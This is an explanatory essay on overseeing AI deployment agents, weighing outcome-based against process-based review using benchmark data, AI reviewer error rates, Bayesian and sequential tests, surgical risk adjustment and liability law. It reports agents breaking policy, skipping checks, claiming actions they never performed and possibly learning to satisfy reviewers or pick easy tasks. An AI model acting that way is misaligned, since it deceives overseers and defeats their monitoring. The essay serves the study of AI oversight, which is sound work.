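| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the shop, an outcome rule would favour Mistral-Large-3 over Kimi-K2-Thinking, and a process rule would do the opposite.

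These rates are much higher than the 10.7% for software, partly because the standard is stricter. A single violation of any kind makes a success corrupt, so an unanswered question counts as much as a forbidden refund. In GPT-5's corrupt airline successes, about 35% of the violations were actions that broke policy, and 30% were misstatements of policy. An overseer deciding on permissions should give more weight to the forbidden actions.

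Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline runs that the reviewer had flagged as corrupt successes, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The reviewer was therefore usually right when it flagged a run, but the check doesn't measure how many violations it missed. The reviewer was GPT-5, the same model as the agent with the fewest violations, and earlier research has found that language models tend to favour their own output.

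### Good steps in failed runs

Reviewers also need to recognise good steps in failed runs, or a process rule won't protect agents from unlucky failures. In ClawTrack, which covers 320 tasks in areas such as finance, law and travel, a language model marks each step from 0 to 1 for keeping to the goal (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and verification of results (v). The marks combine as follows:

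step score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

A run's process score is the average of its step scores. Wu and colleagues required a process score of at least 0.60 as well as a good result, to filter out lucky passes, which they put at 21.2%.

Another reported run failed completely even though its early steps kept to the goal and used information well. The agent did little verification throughout and finally delivered an answer it hadn't checked. The step scores show where the run went wrong, which the outcome alone would not. But leaving the answer unchecked was a bad decision, so the failure wasn't bad luck.

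This is only one case, and Wu and colleagues give no overall rate for failed runs with good steps. The nearest figure is from Sahoo and colleagues, who found that 54.9% of failed software runs stayed fairly close to routes that had worked. They suggest that many of those agents followed a reasonable strategy but made a local error. Neither study provides much evidence about how well reviewers recognise failures that were truly due to bad luck.

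On a sample of 50 steps, ClawTrack's AI reviewer agreed with human experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.851 against 0.874, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But averaging its scores across steps could hide a disastrous one. If an agent takes 20 steps to deploy a change, and scores 0.8 on 19 of them and 0 on the one where it skips the checks, its average is 0.76, above the 0.60 threshold. An overseer should therefore look at the score for the decision that matters as well as the average.

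### Does the result sway an AI reviewer?

Language models learn from text written by people, so they may have picked up people's tendency to judge a decision by its result. Researchers have tested models for hindsight bias, which is closely related. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology studies on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and included two tests of hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) treats a shift in a model's estimate towards the true answer as a sign of the bias. *BiasScope* (2026), which studies AI reviewers, lists hindsight bias among the biases identified from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

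Those models are old or small, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a current AI reviewer has the same bias or that it has none. The company can test its reviewer by adapting Caplan and colleagues' method. It takes 100 deployment logs and writes two endings for each, one with an outage and one without. The AI reviewer then grades the two versions in separate sessions, without stored memory, so that it can't repeat its first grade. If the average score is clearly lower for the versions with an outage, the reviewer is biased.

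It's safer still to hide the outcome from the reviewer. ClawTrack's reviewer sees only the conversation up to the step it is grading, so a later failure can't affect the score. The other two studies are less strict. Cao and colleagues gave their reviewer the benchmark's correct solution to each task, which the agent didn't have, and Sahoo and colleagues' score includes 10 points for passing the tests. Either choice may be reasonable for comparing models, but a company that copied one of them would make its rule for judging decisions depend partly on outcomes.

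### What an agent's written reasoning shows

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can help a reviewer a lot. Mohammadi cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read a model's reasoning could far outperform monitors that saw only its actions and outputs.

An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, though. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examines whether 13 models' stated moral reasoning matches their choices. It cites earlier studies suggesting that models can produce convincing reasoning just by completing familiar patterns. Flynt avoids this problem by scoring only what an agent searched for, retrieved, cited and answered.

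An agent's claims about its actions are easier to test, because the log records what it did. In the airline setting, Cao and colleagues' reviewer found that Mistral-Large-3's claims didn't match the log in 21% of runs. The figure for GPT-5 was 7%, and a recurring pattern was that the agent told the customer it would do something and then never called the tool.

An AI reviewer's explanations call for the same caution, because a detailed explanation doesn't show that the reviewer compared the reply with the log. Mohammadi's step-checking reviewer missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. It discussed the reply in its written explanations for 39 of those cases, and in 11 it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

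An agent's written reasoning is more useful to a reviewer as evidence against the agent than as evidence in its favour. If the agent writes that it will skip the checks to save time, and the log shows that it skipped them, the reviewer has good reason to act even if saving time wasn't the real motive. If the agent writes that the checks passed, the reviewer should look for the test results.

### Error rates to plan for

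The rates in these studies vary too much to give one figure for every reviewer. Until a company has measured its own, these are cautious starting points:

| Review | Bad runs caught | Good runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, for a breach that its rules cover | Nearly all | Few, if the rules allow for valid alternatives |
| AI reviewer that sees only the final message | None reliably, if the message doesn't reveal the fault | Up to a third |
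| AI reviewer that checks each step | About half | About one in ten |

The last row is based on Mohammadi's unplanted faults, where the reviewer caught 6 of 13 bad runs and flagged 4 of 47 others. With so few runs, the true rate could be from 19% to 75% for bad runs and from 2% to 20% for the others. The four flagged runs each repeated a step, so the reviewer may have been partly right to flag them. Today's best models are much more capable than the one Mohammadi tested and may do considerably better, but a company should confirm that on its own logs before relying on it.

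Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deployments and 50 of them involve a bad decision. A reviewer with the error rates in the last row catches 25 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Only 25 of the 120 flagged deployments, or 21%, involve a bad decision. A flag is therefore a good reason for a person to read the log, but not enough to justify a demotion. In the running example, the company should use a rule checker to determine whether the checks ran, and the AI reviewer for questions that rules can't settle.

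The number of flags can also give a false idea of how careless an agent is. If the reviewer catches a share s of bad runs and wrongly flags a share w of good ones, and it flags a share F of all runs, then

share of bad runs = (F − w) / (s − w)

Suppose a reviewer flags 12% of an agent's runs and catches half of the bad ones. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 10% of the good runs, about 5% of all runs are bad. If that false-alarm rate is really 4%, about 17% are bad. An overseer who doesn't know the false-alarm rate can't tell an agent with 5% bad runs from one with 17%.

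The company can measure both rates by planting faults in copies of its own clean logs and comparing each copy with its original, as Mohammadi did. It needs many clean logs, because even with no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 3.6% after 100 logs and 0.9% after 400. People should also read some of the successful runs that the AI reviewer passed, because these may contain faults that nobody thought to plant, and the company's rule should set how many they read. If the agent learns from the reviewer's scores, the company will have to repeat these measurements, because the agent may learn to satisfy the reviewer without making better decisions.

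## When results are evidence about the agent

An overseer whose reviewers miss half of the bad decisions should not ignore outages. A bad result can point to a risk that the decision-maker could have noticed, as with the patient's fall from the hospital bed. Baron and Hershey consider results most useful when evaluators have little other evidence, especially if decision-makers have a motive to misrepresent what they knew.

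People can also learn about the world from results, as with a draw from the mystery deck. If the share of checked deployments that cause outages rises from 2% to 10%, either the company's estimate of the risk was wrong or its checks have stopped working, and demoting the agent would not fix either problem.

### What a result adds to the log

The economist Bengt Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who can't watch a worker and pays according to results, which depend on both effort and luck. Under his informativeness principle, an extra signal is worth using if and only if it provides information about what the worker did that the existing evidence doesn't.

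Holmström started from the result and asked what other evidence would add. An overseer who has a decision record can turn the question round. Let L be the log, R the result and a what the agent did. The result adds nothing if

P(L, R | a) = P(L | a) × P(R | L)

The last term is the chance of the result given the log. Because it doesn't depend on a, someone who has read the log learns nothing more about the agent's conduct from the result. If the chance of an outage depends on what the agent did even after accounting for everything in the log, the last term becomes P(R | L, a) and the result deserves some weight.

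In Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb's version of the principle, a signal has value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio. For an overseer, this ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the agent is careless than if it is careful. In the running example, a careless agent causes an outage in 6% of deployments and a careful one in 2%, so an outage has a likelihood ratio of 3.

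With an ideal record, the outage would add no evidence about whether the agent is careful. Suppose the log proves that the agent ran the checks, and careful agents differ from careless ones only in running them. The chance of an outage is then 2% for either kind of agent, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Real records fall short of this. The reviewer's questions may leave out what mattered, such as whether the agent looked at the traffic forecast. The log may show that the agent opened a file but not whether it used the contents, and an AI reviewer may miss a fault that the record clearly shows. In each case a careless agent can pass review, so an outage is still evidence that the agent was careless.

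Holmström proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. He didn't show how much value, which matters when someone has to spend time reading the logs. He also noted that an employer can save money by gathering the extra information either only after bad results or at random. Of these two methods, only random checks can reveal that a good result came from luck.

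The cause of a failure also affects how strongly it counts as evidence about the agent. In one of Holmström's examples, an employer pays a repairman according to how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns start in parts the repairman can't control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when he couldn't control that part. Likewise, an outage that began with a power failure at the cloud provider should count for little or nothing against the agent.

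Other agents' results can help identify the cause. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that comparing people who face the same conditions filters out some of the luck. If five other agents' deployments failed on the same afternoon, the failures probably had a common cause.

In Holmström's model of incentives, the employer already knows how hard the worker will try, because the contract makes that level of effort the worker's best choice. Holmström found it surprising that the best contract still rewards and punishes as if the employer were inferring effort from the results. An AI agent's overseer doesn't know what kind of agent it has, so it really is inferring something when it judges the agent by results.

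### Updating the estimate

Suppose a company has found that 20% of the agents it tries are careless. The odds that a new agent is careless are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule says how to revise them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After one outage the odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. A clean deployment has a likelihood ratio of 0.94 / 0.98, or about 0.96, so it barely changes the estimate. Twenty of them in a row bring the odds down to

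0.25 × (0.94 / 0.98)^20 ≈ 0.109

or a probability of about 10%. It takes about 26 clean deployments to cancel one outage.

The same rule covers evidence from the logs. Take an AI reviewer with the cautious error rates suggested earlier, which catches half of the bad runs and wrongly flags a tenth of the good ones. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. If the reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with outages, the company can multiply the ratios together:

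| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the agent is careless |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 20% |
| One outage | 3 | 43% |
| Two outages in a row | 9 | 69% |
| 20 clean deployments | 0.43 | 10% |
| One log flagged | 5 | 56% |
| One log not flagged | 0.56 | 12% |
| One outage, log not flagged | 1.67 | 29% |

Even this mediocre reviewer provides stronger evidence than the outcome does. One unflagged log is as reassuring as about 14 clean deployments. But the company can't treat ten unflagged logs as independent and multiply their ratios, because a reviewer that misses a certain kind of fault once will tend to miss it again.

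In the example, demoting the agent so that it needs approval makes sense only if it is more than 50% likely to be careless. A careful agent that deploys on its own is worth 3 units per deployment and a careless one is worth nothing, while waiting for approval is worth 1.5 either way. One outage raises the probability that the agent is careless to 43%, which is below the threshold. So if the company investigates the incident and finds nothing else against the agent, it should end any temporary hold and leave the agent's permissions alone.

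That conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure. One outage would raise the estimate to 75% if half of agents were careless, but to only 14% if 5% were. A company with years of experience of similar agents can estimate the starting figure from its records. For a new kind of agent, the figure is close to a guess, and the company should check whether other plausible guesses would change its decision.

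### How many results are enough?

An overseer who watches results arrive doesn't have to fix the length of the trial in advance. The sequential probability ratio test lets the evidence decide when to stop:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply it by 3 after each outage and by 0.94 / 0.98 after each clean deployment.
3. Demote the agent if the score reaches an upper limit, clear it if the score falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keep going.

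The limits follow from the error rates that the company will accept. Suppose it is willing to demote 5% of careful agents and clear 10% of careless ones. The usual formulas give

upper limit = (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 18

lower limit = 0.10 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.105

Three outages multiply the score by 27. Nine clean deployments among them reduce it to 18.6, which is still above the demotion threshold of 18, but a tenth takes it below. The test therefore demotes an agent that has three outages within 12 deployments or four within 40. It clears an agent after 55 clean deployments in a row, or after 82 deployments if there is one outage among them.

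This test is far more accurate than demoting an agent after any outage, a rule that demoted a third of the careful agents over 20 deployments. But it takes roughly 100 deployments on average, during which a careless agent would cause about six outages, a loss of 600 units. A company that reads the logs will usually know much sooner whether the agent is careless.

The test demotes 5% of careful agents, but the share of demotions that are mistakes also depends on how many agents are careless. If 20% of the company's agents are careless, an agent whose score reaches 18 has an 82% chance of being careless. If only 2% are careless, that chance is 27%, and most of the agents the company demotes at that score are careful.

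The multiplication also assumes that outages are independent. If one corrupted database causes three outages, the company should count them as one piece of evidence.

The company has to choose its test before the results come in, as a dispute over heart transplants shows. St George's Hospital in London suspended its transplant programme in 2000 because of concern about deaths. Newspapers reported that 80% of the last ten patients had died. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, went back over all 371 transplants, after which 79 patients (21%) had died within 30 days. They compared the record with a benchmark death rate of 15%, using seven methods:

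| Method | High death rate at the end of the series? | Chance of a false alarm somewhere in the series |
|---|---|---|
| Average death rate differs from 15% | Yes | 17% |
| Death rate clearly above 20% | No | 28% |
| Eight or more deaths in any ten operations | No | 0.2% |
| Five deaths in a row | No | 2.3% |
| Sequential probability ratio test | Yes | 5% |
| Cumulative sum chart | Yes | 11% |
| Chart comparing the hospital with its own past | No | 25% |

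Three tests supported closing the programme and four supported keeping it open, so people could have picked one to suit the decision they wanted. As Poloniecki and colleagues point out, nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of a test chosen after the bad results appear. Someone who repeats an ordinary significance test after every operation will also get a false alarm eventually.

The hospital may still have had a problem. Among the last 132 patients, whose risk factors were on record, about twice as many died as those factors predicted. The 15% benchmark was also generous, since the national figures that Poloniecki and colleagues found ranged from about 9% to 12%. The hospital's medical director co-wrote the paper, but the fact that it reports these figures suggests little favouritism.

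### Disasters that haven't happened yet

Some failures are too rare and too harmful to wait for several of them before judging an agent. For example, an agent with access to a customer database might one day delete it. Overseers then have to decide how much a clean record proves.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple answer from the statistician Hanley. If an event has a true rate of r, the chance that it never happens in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

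(1 − r)^n = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 3/n when n is above about 30. This is the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, an overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, or one run in a thousand. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. Depending on the series, the true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

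Suppose the company would lose 10,000 units if the agent deleted the database. At a rate of one deletion in a thousand deployments, the average loss is 10 units per deployment, more than three times what a careful deployment earns. The company would need about 10,000 clean runs to show that the average loss is below 3 units.

The same arithmetic is a problem for the makers of driverless cars. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND study which found that it would take 275 million miles of test driving without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a death rate of about one per 100 million miles. Covering that distance would take 100 cars driving day and night for 12.5 years.

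Other evidence can shorten the wait. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask an assessor for one limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some target. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and their method uses the one that makes the system look worst. Let θ be the prior confidence, t the target rate and p the rate the assessor wants to rule out. After n runs without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the true rate is no higher than p:

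θ(1 − t)^n / [θ(1 − t)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the company is 90% confident that the agent deletes a database in at most one run in 10,000. By this formula, it needs about 830 clean runs, instead of 3,000, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

The company needs evidence for its 90%, and a language model's good behaviour so far is a poor source because the formula would count the same runs twice. Zhao and colleagues rely instead on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For a deployment agent, that could be a database that rejects every delete command from the agent's account.

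*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) suggests expanding a new system's operation in steps, so that the risk stays small while evidence of safe operation builds up. An agent might start with databases that the company could restore within minutes.

These calculations also depend on labelling each run correctly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car should brake. It can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the two. They found that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a good result can be hard to label, since a safe outcome after braking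 doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Similarly, if an agent holds back a change and the site stays up, someone has to try the change on a test copy to find out whether the agent was right.

### Allowing for difficult work

Results are also misleading when agents do work of different difficulty. Suppose a careful agent causes an outage in 0.5% of text changes and 10% of database migrations. One agent makes 90 text changes and 10 migrations, and another makes 10 text changes and 90 migrations. On average, the first will cause 1.45 outages and the second 9.05, about six times as many, even though both agents are equally careful.

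Hospitals have the same problem with surgeons. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) studied 6,994 heart operations at a British centre from 1992 to 1998. Within 30 days of surgery, 6.6% of the patients had died. The paper used data from the first two years to estimate each patient's risk of death from age, kidney function and other facts known before the operation. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

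Their chart keeps a running score for each surgeon. It looks for a doubling of the odds of death, and adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio after every operation. If p is the patient's estimated risk, the score changes by

log(2 / (1 + p)) if the patient dies

−log(1 + p) if the patient survives

If a patient with a 2.5% risk of dying dies, 0.67 is added to the score, while survival subtracts only about 0.02. For a high-risk patient in the example, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. The chart signals a problem when the score reaches 4.5. For a surgeon performing as expected, this would happen by chance about once in 9,600 operations.

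The trainee surgeons' death rate was just 2.5%. Without adjustment for risk, a companion chart for detecting improvement signalled in March 1995 that the trainees were doing unusually well. The unadjusted chart for one experienced surgeon signalled unusually poor results near the end of 1994. Both signals disappeared after adjustment for risk. The trainees had been getting easier cases, and when an operation went seriously wrong, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on that surgeon's record. A company that attributes each outage to whoever finished the deployment would make the same mistake when an agent hands a failing change to an engineer.

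The score on this chart can't fall below zero, so a surgeon can't build up credit from years of good results. An agent's score should have the same floor. If the company let the sequential test's score keep falling through 500 clean deployments, and the agent then became careless, the score would reach the limit for demotion only after 22 outages in a row.

An alternative is to add up the actual deaths and subtract the expected ones, which is easier to explain but slower to detect a change. When the odds of death doubled, this method took an average of 485 operations to signal, compared with 215 for the likelihood scores at the same rate of false alarms. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, reached the same conclusion in later simulations.

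An adjusted score is only as accurate as its risk estimate. Steiner and colleagues say they left lung disease and awkward arteries out of their estimate, partly because surgeons could exaggerate these to make their results look better. For the same reason, a company shouldn't let an agent rate the difficulty of its own tasks. It should also watch for agents that respond to the scoring by choosing easy tasks. Steiner and colleagues add that an independent expert should examine the deaths behind any signal, because the cause may be an unrecorded risk or another member of the team. Similarly, if an AI agent's outage count produces a signal, the company should read the logs to look for the cause.

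### Does a bigger outage count for more?

In Holmström's insurance example, a householder can take precautions that make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. A burglary is therefore evidence about whether the householder took precautions, and the size of the loss adds no further evidence. So the insurer should make the householder pay a fixed amount towards any burglary and cover the rest.

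Baron and Hershey, on the other hand, call severity "a clue to the degree of negligence" when it's hard to know what someone knew. The two positions are compatible, because it depends on whether carelessness affects the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. Suppose that 10% of a careful agent's outages are major. If careless agents have the same share, the size of an outage is irrelevant. But careless agents may also neglect to keep the old version ready, so that 30% of their outages become major ones. Starting from 20% again, the estimates are:

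| Share of careless agents' outages that are major | After a minor outage | After a major outage |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as for careful agents | 43% | 43% |
| 30% | 37% | 69% |

An overseer should therefore ask why the outage lasted so long. Its length is evidence against the agent if it lasted six hours because the agent had no way to restore the old version, but not if it did so because the engineer on call slept through the alarm. If the log already shows whether the agent had the old version ready, the length of the outage adds no evidence on that point.

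A serious outage can justify more caution even when it isn't evidence of carelessness. Suppose the company assumed that an outage costs 100 units on average, and a bad one shows that the average is 150. Deploying without approval is now worth 2 units per deployment if the agent is careful and −3 if it is careless, while waiting for approval is worth 1.25. Requiring approval is therefore better if the agent is more than 15% likely to be careless, down from 50% before the outage. The company may be right to restrict an agent after such an outage, and should record that it did so because outages cost more than it had thought.

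### When the old record stops applying

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts tests toward a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. That would be a severe rule for AI agents. An agent that makes ten deployments a week needs about ten weeks to complete the sequential test, so if its developer replaced the model every two months, the test would usually have to restart before it finished.

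*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that also applies to the present situation. In its example, a trading agent passes its evaluation in calm markets. When markets become turbulent, the results are still valid, but they no longer support letting the agent trade alone. The proposed system tracks which conditions each piece of evidence depends on and reconsiders only the evidence that a change affects. So far, it has been tested only in simulated trading.

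If a company replaces the model behind its deployment agent, it can no longer be sure of anything it has learned about the agent's habits. Its knowledge of the website, such as how often a properly checked change still fails, should mostly still hold. If the company instead moves the website to a new database system, the agent will probably still run the checks, but they may no longer catch the faults that matter.

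Zhao and colleagues treat a major update, or a move to a new environment, as a change in the failure rate. The assessor has to state how the old rate and the new one are related, and that statement determines how much the old record counts. A simplified version shows the idea. After 55 clean deployments, an agent that started with a 20% chance of being careless has a 2.5% chance. The developer then replaces the model. Suppose the company thinks there is a 70% chance that the new version behaves like the old one, and a 30% chance that it is no better known than a completely new agent. The estimate becomes

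0.7 × 2.5% + 0.3 × 20% ≈ 7.7%

and about 29 more clean deployments would bring it back to 2.5%. The 70% is a judgement, but by writing it down the company lets other people challenge it. Treating the whole old record as current amounts to choosing 100% without saying so.

Changes in the setting are easier to miss than a new model, because nobody announces them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends retesting agents over time, since their reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions drift from those of the original tests. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-critical machine learning, estimates failure rates separately for each situation. A good record on text changes then doesn't count as evidence that an agent can handle database migrations, but each record is shorter, so it takes longer to gather enough results to draw a conclusion.

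*Soei* (2026), a proposal for overseeing coding agents, would automatically demote an agent if its live results or its results on a replay of saved test cases got worse, for instance after a model upgrade. The replay is likely to give the earlier warning, because on the day of an upgrade a company can start the new version from 100 saved decision points and count how often it skips the checks, without waiting for an outage.

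## What each rule rewards

The company's rule for demotions affects which agents keep their permissions. If an agent responds to rewards, as people do and a learning agent may, the rule also affects how the agent behaves. Even a rule that separates careful agents from careless ones fairly well can lead the careful ones to cut corners or avoid risks worth taking.

### How much should a demotion cost?

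Suppose the deployment agent keeps the gain from each deployment and bears none of the cost of an outage. The company demotes it after any outage, which costs the agent D units. Its three options are then worth

run the checks and deploy: 5 − 0.02D

wait for approval: 2 − 0.005D

skip the checks and deploy: 6 − 0.06D

Skipping the checks pays best when D is below 25, running them and deploying pays best between 25 and 200, and waiting pays best above 200. Three values of D show the pattern:

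| Cost of a demotion (D) | Check and deploy | Wait | Skip the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.95 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 300 | −1 | 0.5 | −12 |

An outcome rule can therefore produce good decisions without anyone reading a log. At D = 100, the cost of an outage to the company, the agent's figures match the company's. The rule is still unfair to unlucky agents, because a careful agent loses an average of 2 units per deployment through no fault of its own. But that loss doesn't change which choice is best for the agent.

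The penalty has to be proportional to the harm. On the busiest day of the year, when an outage costs 300 units, the agent ought to wait, but a penalty of 100 would still leave it better off deploying. A penalty of 300 all year would make it wait on ordinary days too, costing the company 1.5 units each time.

Demotions don't come with a price in units, so the company has to work out what one costs the agent. Suppose a demoted agent must wait for approval for its next m deployments and then gets its permissions back. A careful agent averages 50 deployments per outage and gains 3 units more on each than it would by waiting. That makes 150 extra units in every 50 + m deployments. A careless agent averages about 16.7 deployments per outage and gains 4 extra units on each, or 66.7 in every 16.7 + m. Being careful pays better if

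150 / (50 + m) > 66.7 / (16.7 + m)

which holds when m is above 10. For an agent that makes ten deployments a week, a demotion has to last more than a week to discourage skipping the checks.

A demotion of this kind, however long it lasts, never makes needless waiting worthwhile for the agent, because all it would gain is not being made to wait later. The agent becomes too cautious only if an outage has some other bad consequence for it, which could happen if the developer replaces any version that has caused one.

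The same reasoning applies to a process rule. Skipping the checks saves the agent 1 unit, so the extra risk of demotion, multiplied by D, has to come to more than 1. Here are the figures for three rules, assuming that the reviewers never flag a deployment that a person approved:

| The company demotes the agent after | Chance if it skips the checks | Chance if it runs them | Running the checks pays when D is above | Waiting pays best when D is above |
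|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outage | 6% | 2% | 25 | 200 |
| A flag from an AI reviewer with the cautious error rates | 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 30 |
| A rule checker finds that the checks didn't run | About 100% | About 0% | 1 | Never |

A demotion penalty of 100 units works well under the outcome rule but would make the agent wait needlessly under the AI reviewer's rule, because the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of careful deployments, while only 2% of careful deployments cause an outage. With a reliable rule checker, even a very small penalty is enough.

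In this calculation, wrongly demoting careful agents weakens the incentive to run the checks exactly as much as sparing careless agents at the same rate. People seem to react differently. In a laboratory experiment, Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) found that failing to reward deserving workers did significantly more harm than rewarding undeserving ones. They had predicted this from loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. An AI agent may not share that tendency, but the staff who run it probably do.

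### Strict liability and negligence

Accident law has a similar pair of rules. Under strict liability, people who cause harm pay for it however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than due care, the level of care the law requires.

Both rules can make people careful. In the running example, compare each option's cost to the agent and its average harm with those of skipping the checks:

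| Choice | Cost of the precaution | Average harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the checks | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Run the checks and deploy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait for approval | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Someone who has to pay for all the harm will run the checks, because that gives the lowest total cost. Someone liable only for skipping the checks will also run them, since that costs 1 unit instead of 6.

The rules differ in how often they lead people to undertake a risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of drivers who sometimes hit pedestrians even when they drive carefully. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing, so they consider only their own benefit when deciding how much to drive. Some will drive on a whim even though each trip puts pedestrians at risk. Under strict liability, they also have to weigh the harm a trip may cause, so they drive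 less.

An agent could make the same mistake with trivial changes. Suppose a cosmetic change gains 1 unit but, even after the checks, has a 2% chance of causing an outage. The company loses 1 unit per change on average. Under a process rule, the agent keeps its gain and risks nothing, so it deploys every such change. The company would lose about 1,000 units over a thousand of them, and reviewers who look only at whether the checks ran would find nothing wrong. Under an outcome rule with D = 100, each change is worth −1 to the agent, so the agent would leave it alone or bundle it with others.

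Shavell points out that the same problem affects anything else the standard of care leaves out. If courts don't consider a firm's research into safer technology, the firm will do too little of it. Similarly, an agent that only has to run the existing tests has no reason to write better ones. Courts rarely include the amount of activity in the standard, because they would have to decide, say, how many miles a person ought to drive. A company can include it more easily, for example by requiring each deployment to meet a minimum value.

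A process rule also needs a known standard. A court applying strict liability only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was, but to judge negligence it must also know what careful people would have done. The company probably knows the standard for a routine software deployment, but it may not for a new kind of task.

Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that they are wrong to require the activity to be uncommon. If that's right, an overseer shouldn't exempt an agent's work from an outcome rule just because it is routine.

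Shavell's original comparison assumes that courts judge care without error, that using them costs nothing and that nobody minds risk. He acknowledges that his analysis can't explain why negligence is the dominant rule in Anglo-American and Western European law. He also proves that when two strangers can both affect the risk, as a driver and a pedestrian can, no liability rule based on their care and the losses gives both of them the right incentives. For that, each would have to bear the whole loss, but damages only move the loss from one to the other. A company has more freedom, because demoting an agent doesn't compensate anyone. After an outage, it can restrict the agent and hold the engineers who maintain the tests responsible.

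### Bonuses for the worse lottery

These calculations assume that overseers apply the rule as written. An overseer who intends to judge decisions but is swayed by results may end up rewarding the wrong ones. Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, tested this at the Toulouse School of Economics. One participant, called the agent, chose between two lotteries for another, the principal, who kept the winnings. A virtual wheel of fortune then selected one of three equally likely results. In one version the lotteries paid these amounts in euros:

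| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | 19.98 | 10.76 | 1.54 |
| Worse lottery | 1.09 | 19.53 | 10.31 |

The better lottery has the same three prizes as the worse one, with 45 cents added to each, so nobody who prefers more money has a reason to choose the worse lottery before the wheel turns. Even so, the worse lottery pays more than the better one in two cases out of three.

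After seeing the agent's choice and what each lottery would have paid, the principal gave a €10 bonus either to that agent or to another one picked at random, so withholding it from the agent saved no money. On average, the 73 principals rewarded the agent 61% of the time for choosing the better lottery and 67% of the time for choosing the worse one, a small but statistically significant gap (p = 0.005). Twenty-two of them were more likely to reward the worse choice even though they chose the better lottery for themselves. Among 68 other principals, who had to decide on the bonus before the wheel turned, only 6 did this, and the group as a whole favoured the better lottery by 28 percentage points.

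This reversal appeared in only one of the four pairs of lotteries. In the other three, where the better lottery had a larger advantage, bonuses still favoured it by 11 to 31 points, though less strongly than when principals decided in advance.

Loewenfeld explains the bonuses with a simple model. Let λ be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a principal puts on the result. The principal rewards a choice if

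λ × (its lead over the alternative in this result) + (1 − λ) × (its lead on average) > 0

In the table, the worse lottery is 45 cents behind on average but €8.77 ahead in two of the three results. A principal who gives the result a weight (λ) of just over 0.05 will therefore reward choosing the worse lottery in both of those cases. For the deployment agent, skipping the checks is 3 units behind on average but 1 unit ahead whenever the site would have stayed up anyway. An overseer would reward skipping on those days if λ were above 0.75.

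That is a high threshold, but many principals were above it. Loewenfeld could estimate λ for 62 of them. It was above 0.9 for 42% and below 0.1 for about 18%. If overseers are like these principals, at least two in five would reward an agent for skipping the checks on most clean days, even though they could see it had skipped them.

In the version shown above, 58% of the agents foresaw the bias, expecting a better chance of a bonus if they chose the worse lottery. In the second pair, 53% expected the same, although bonuses there favoured the better lottery.

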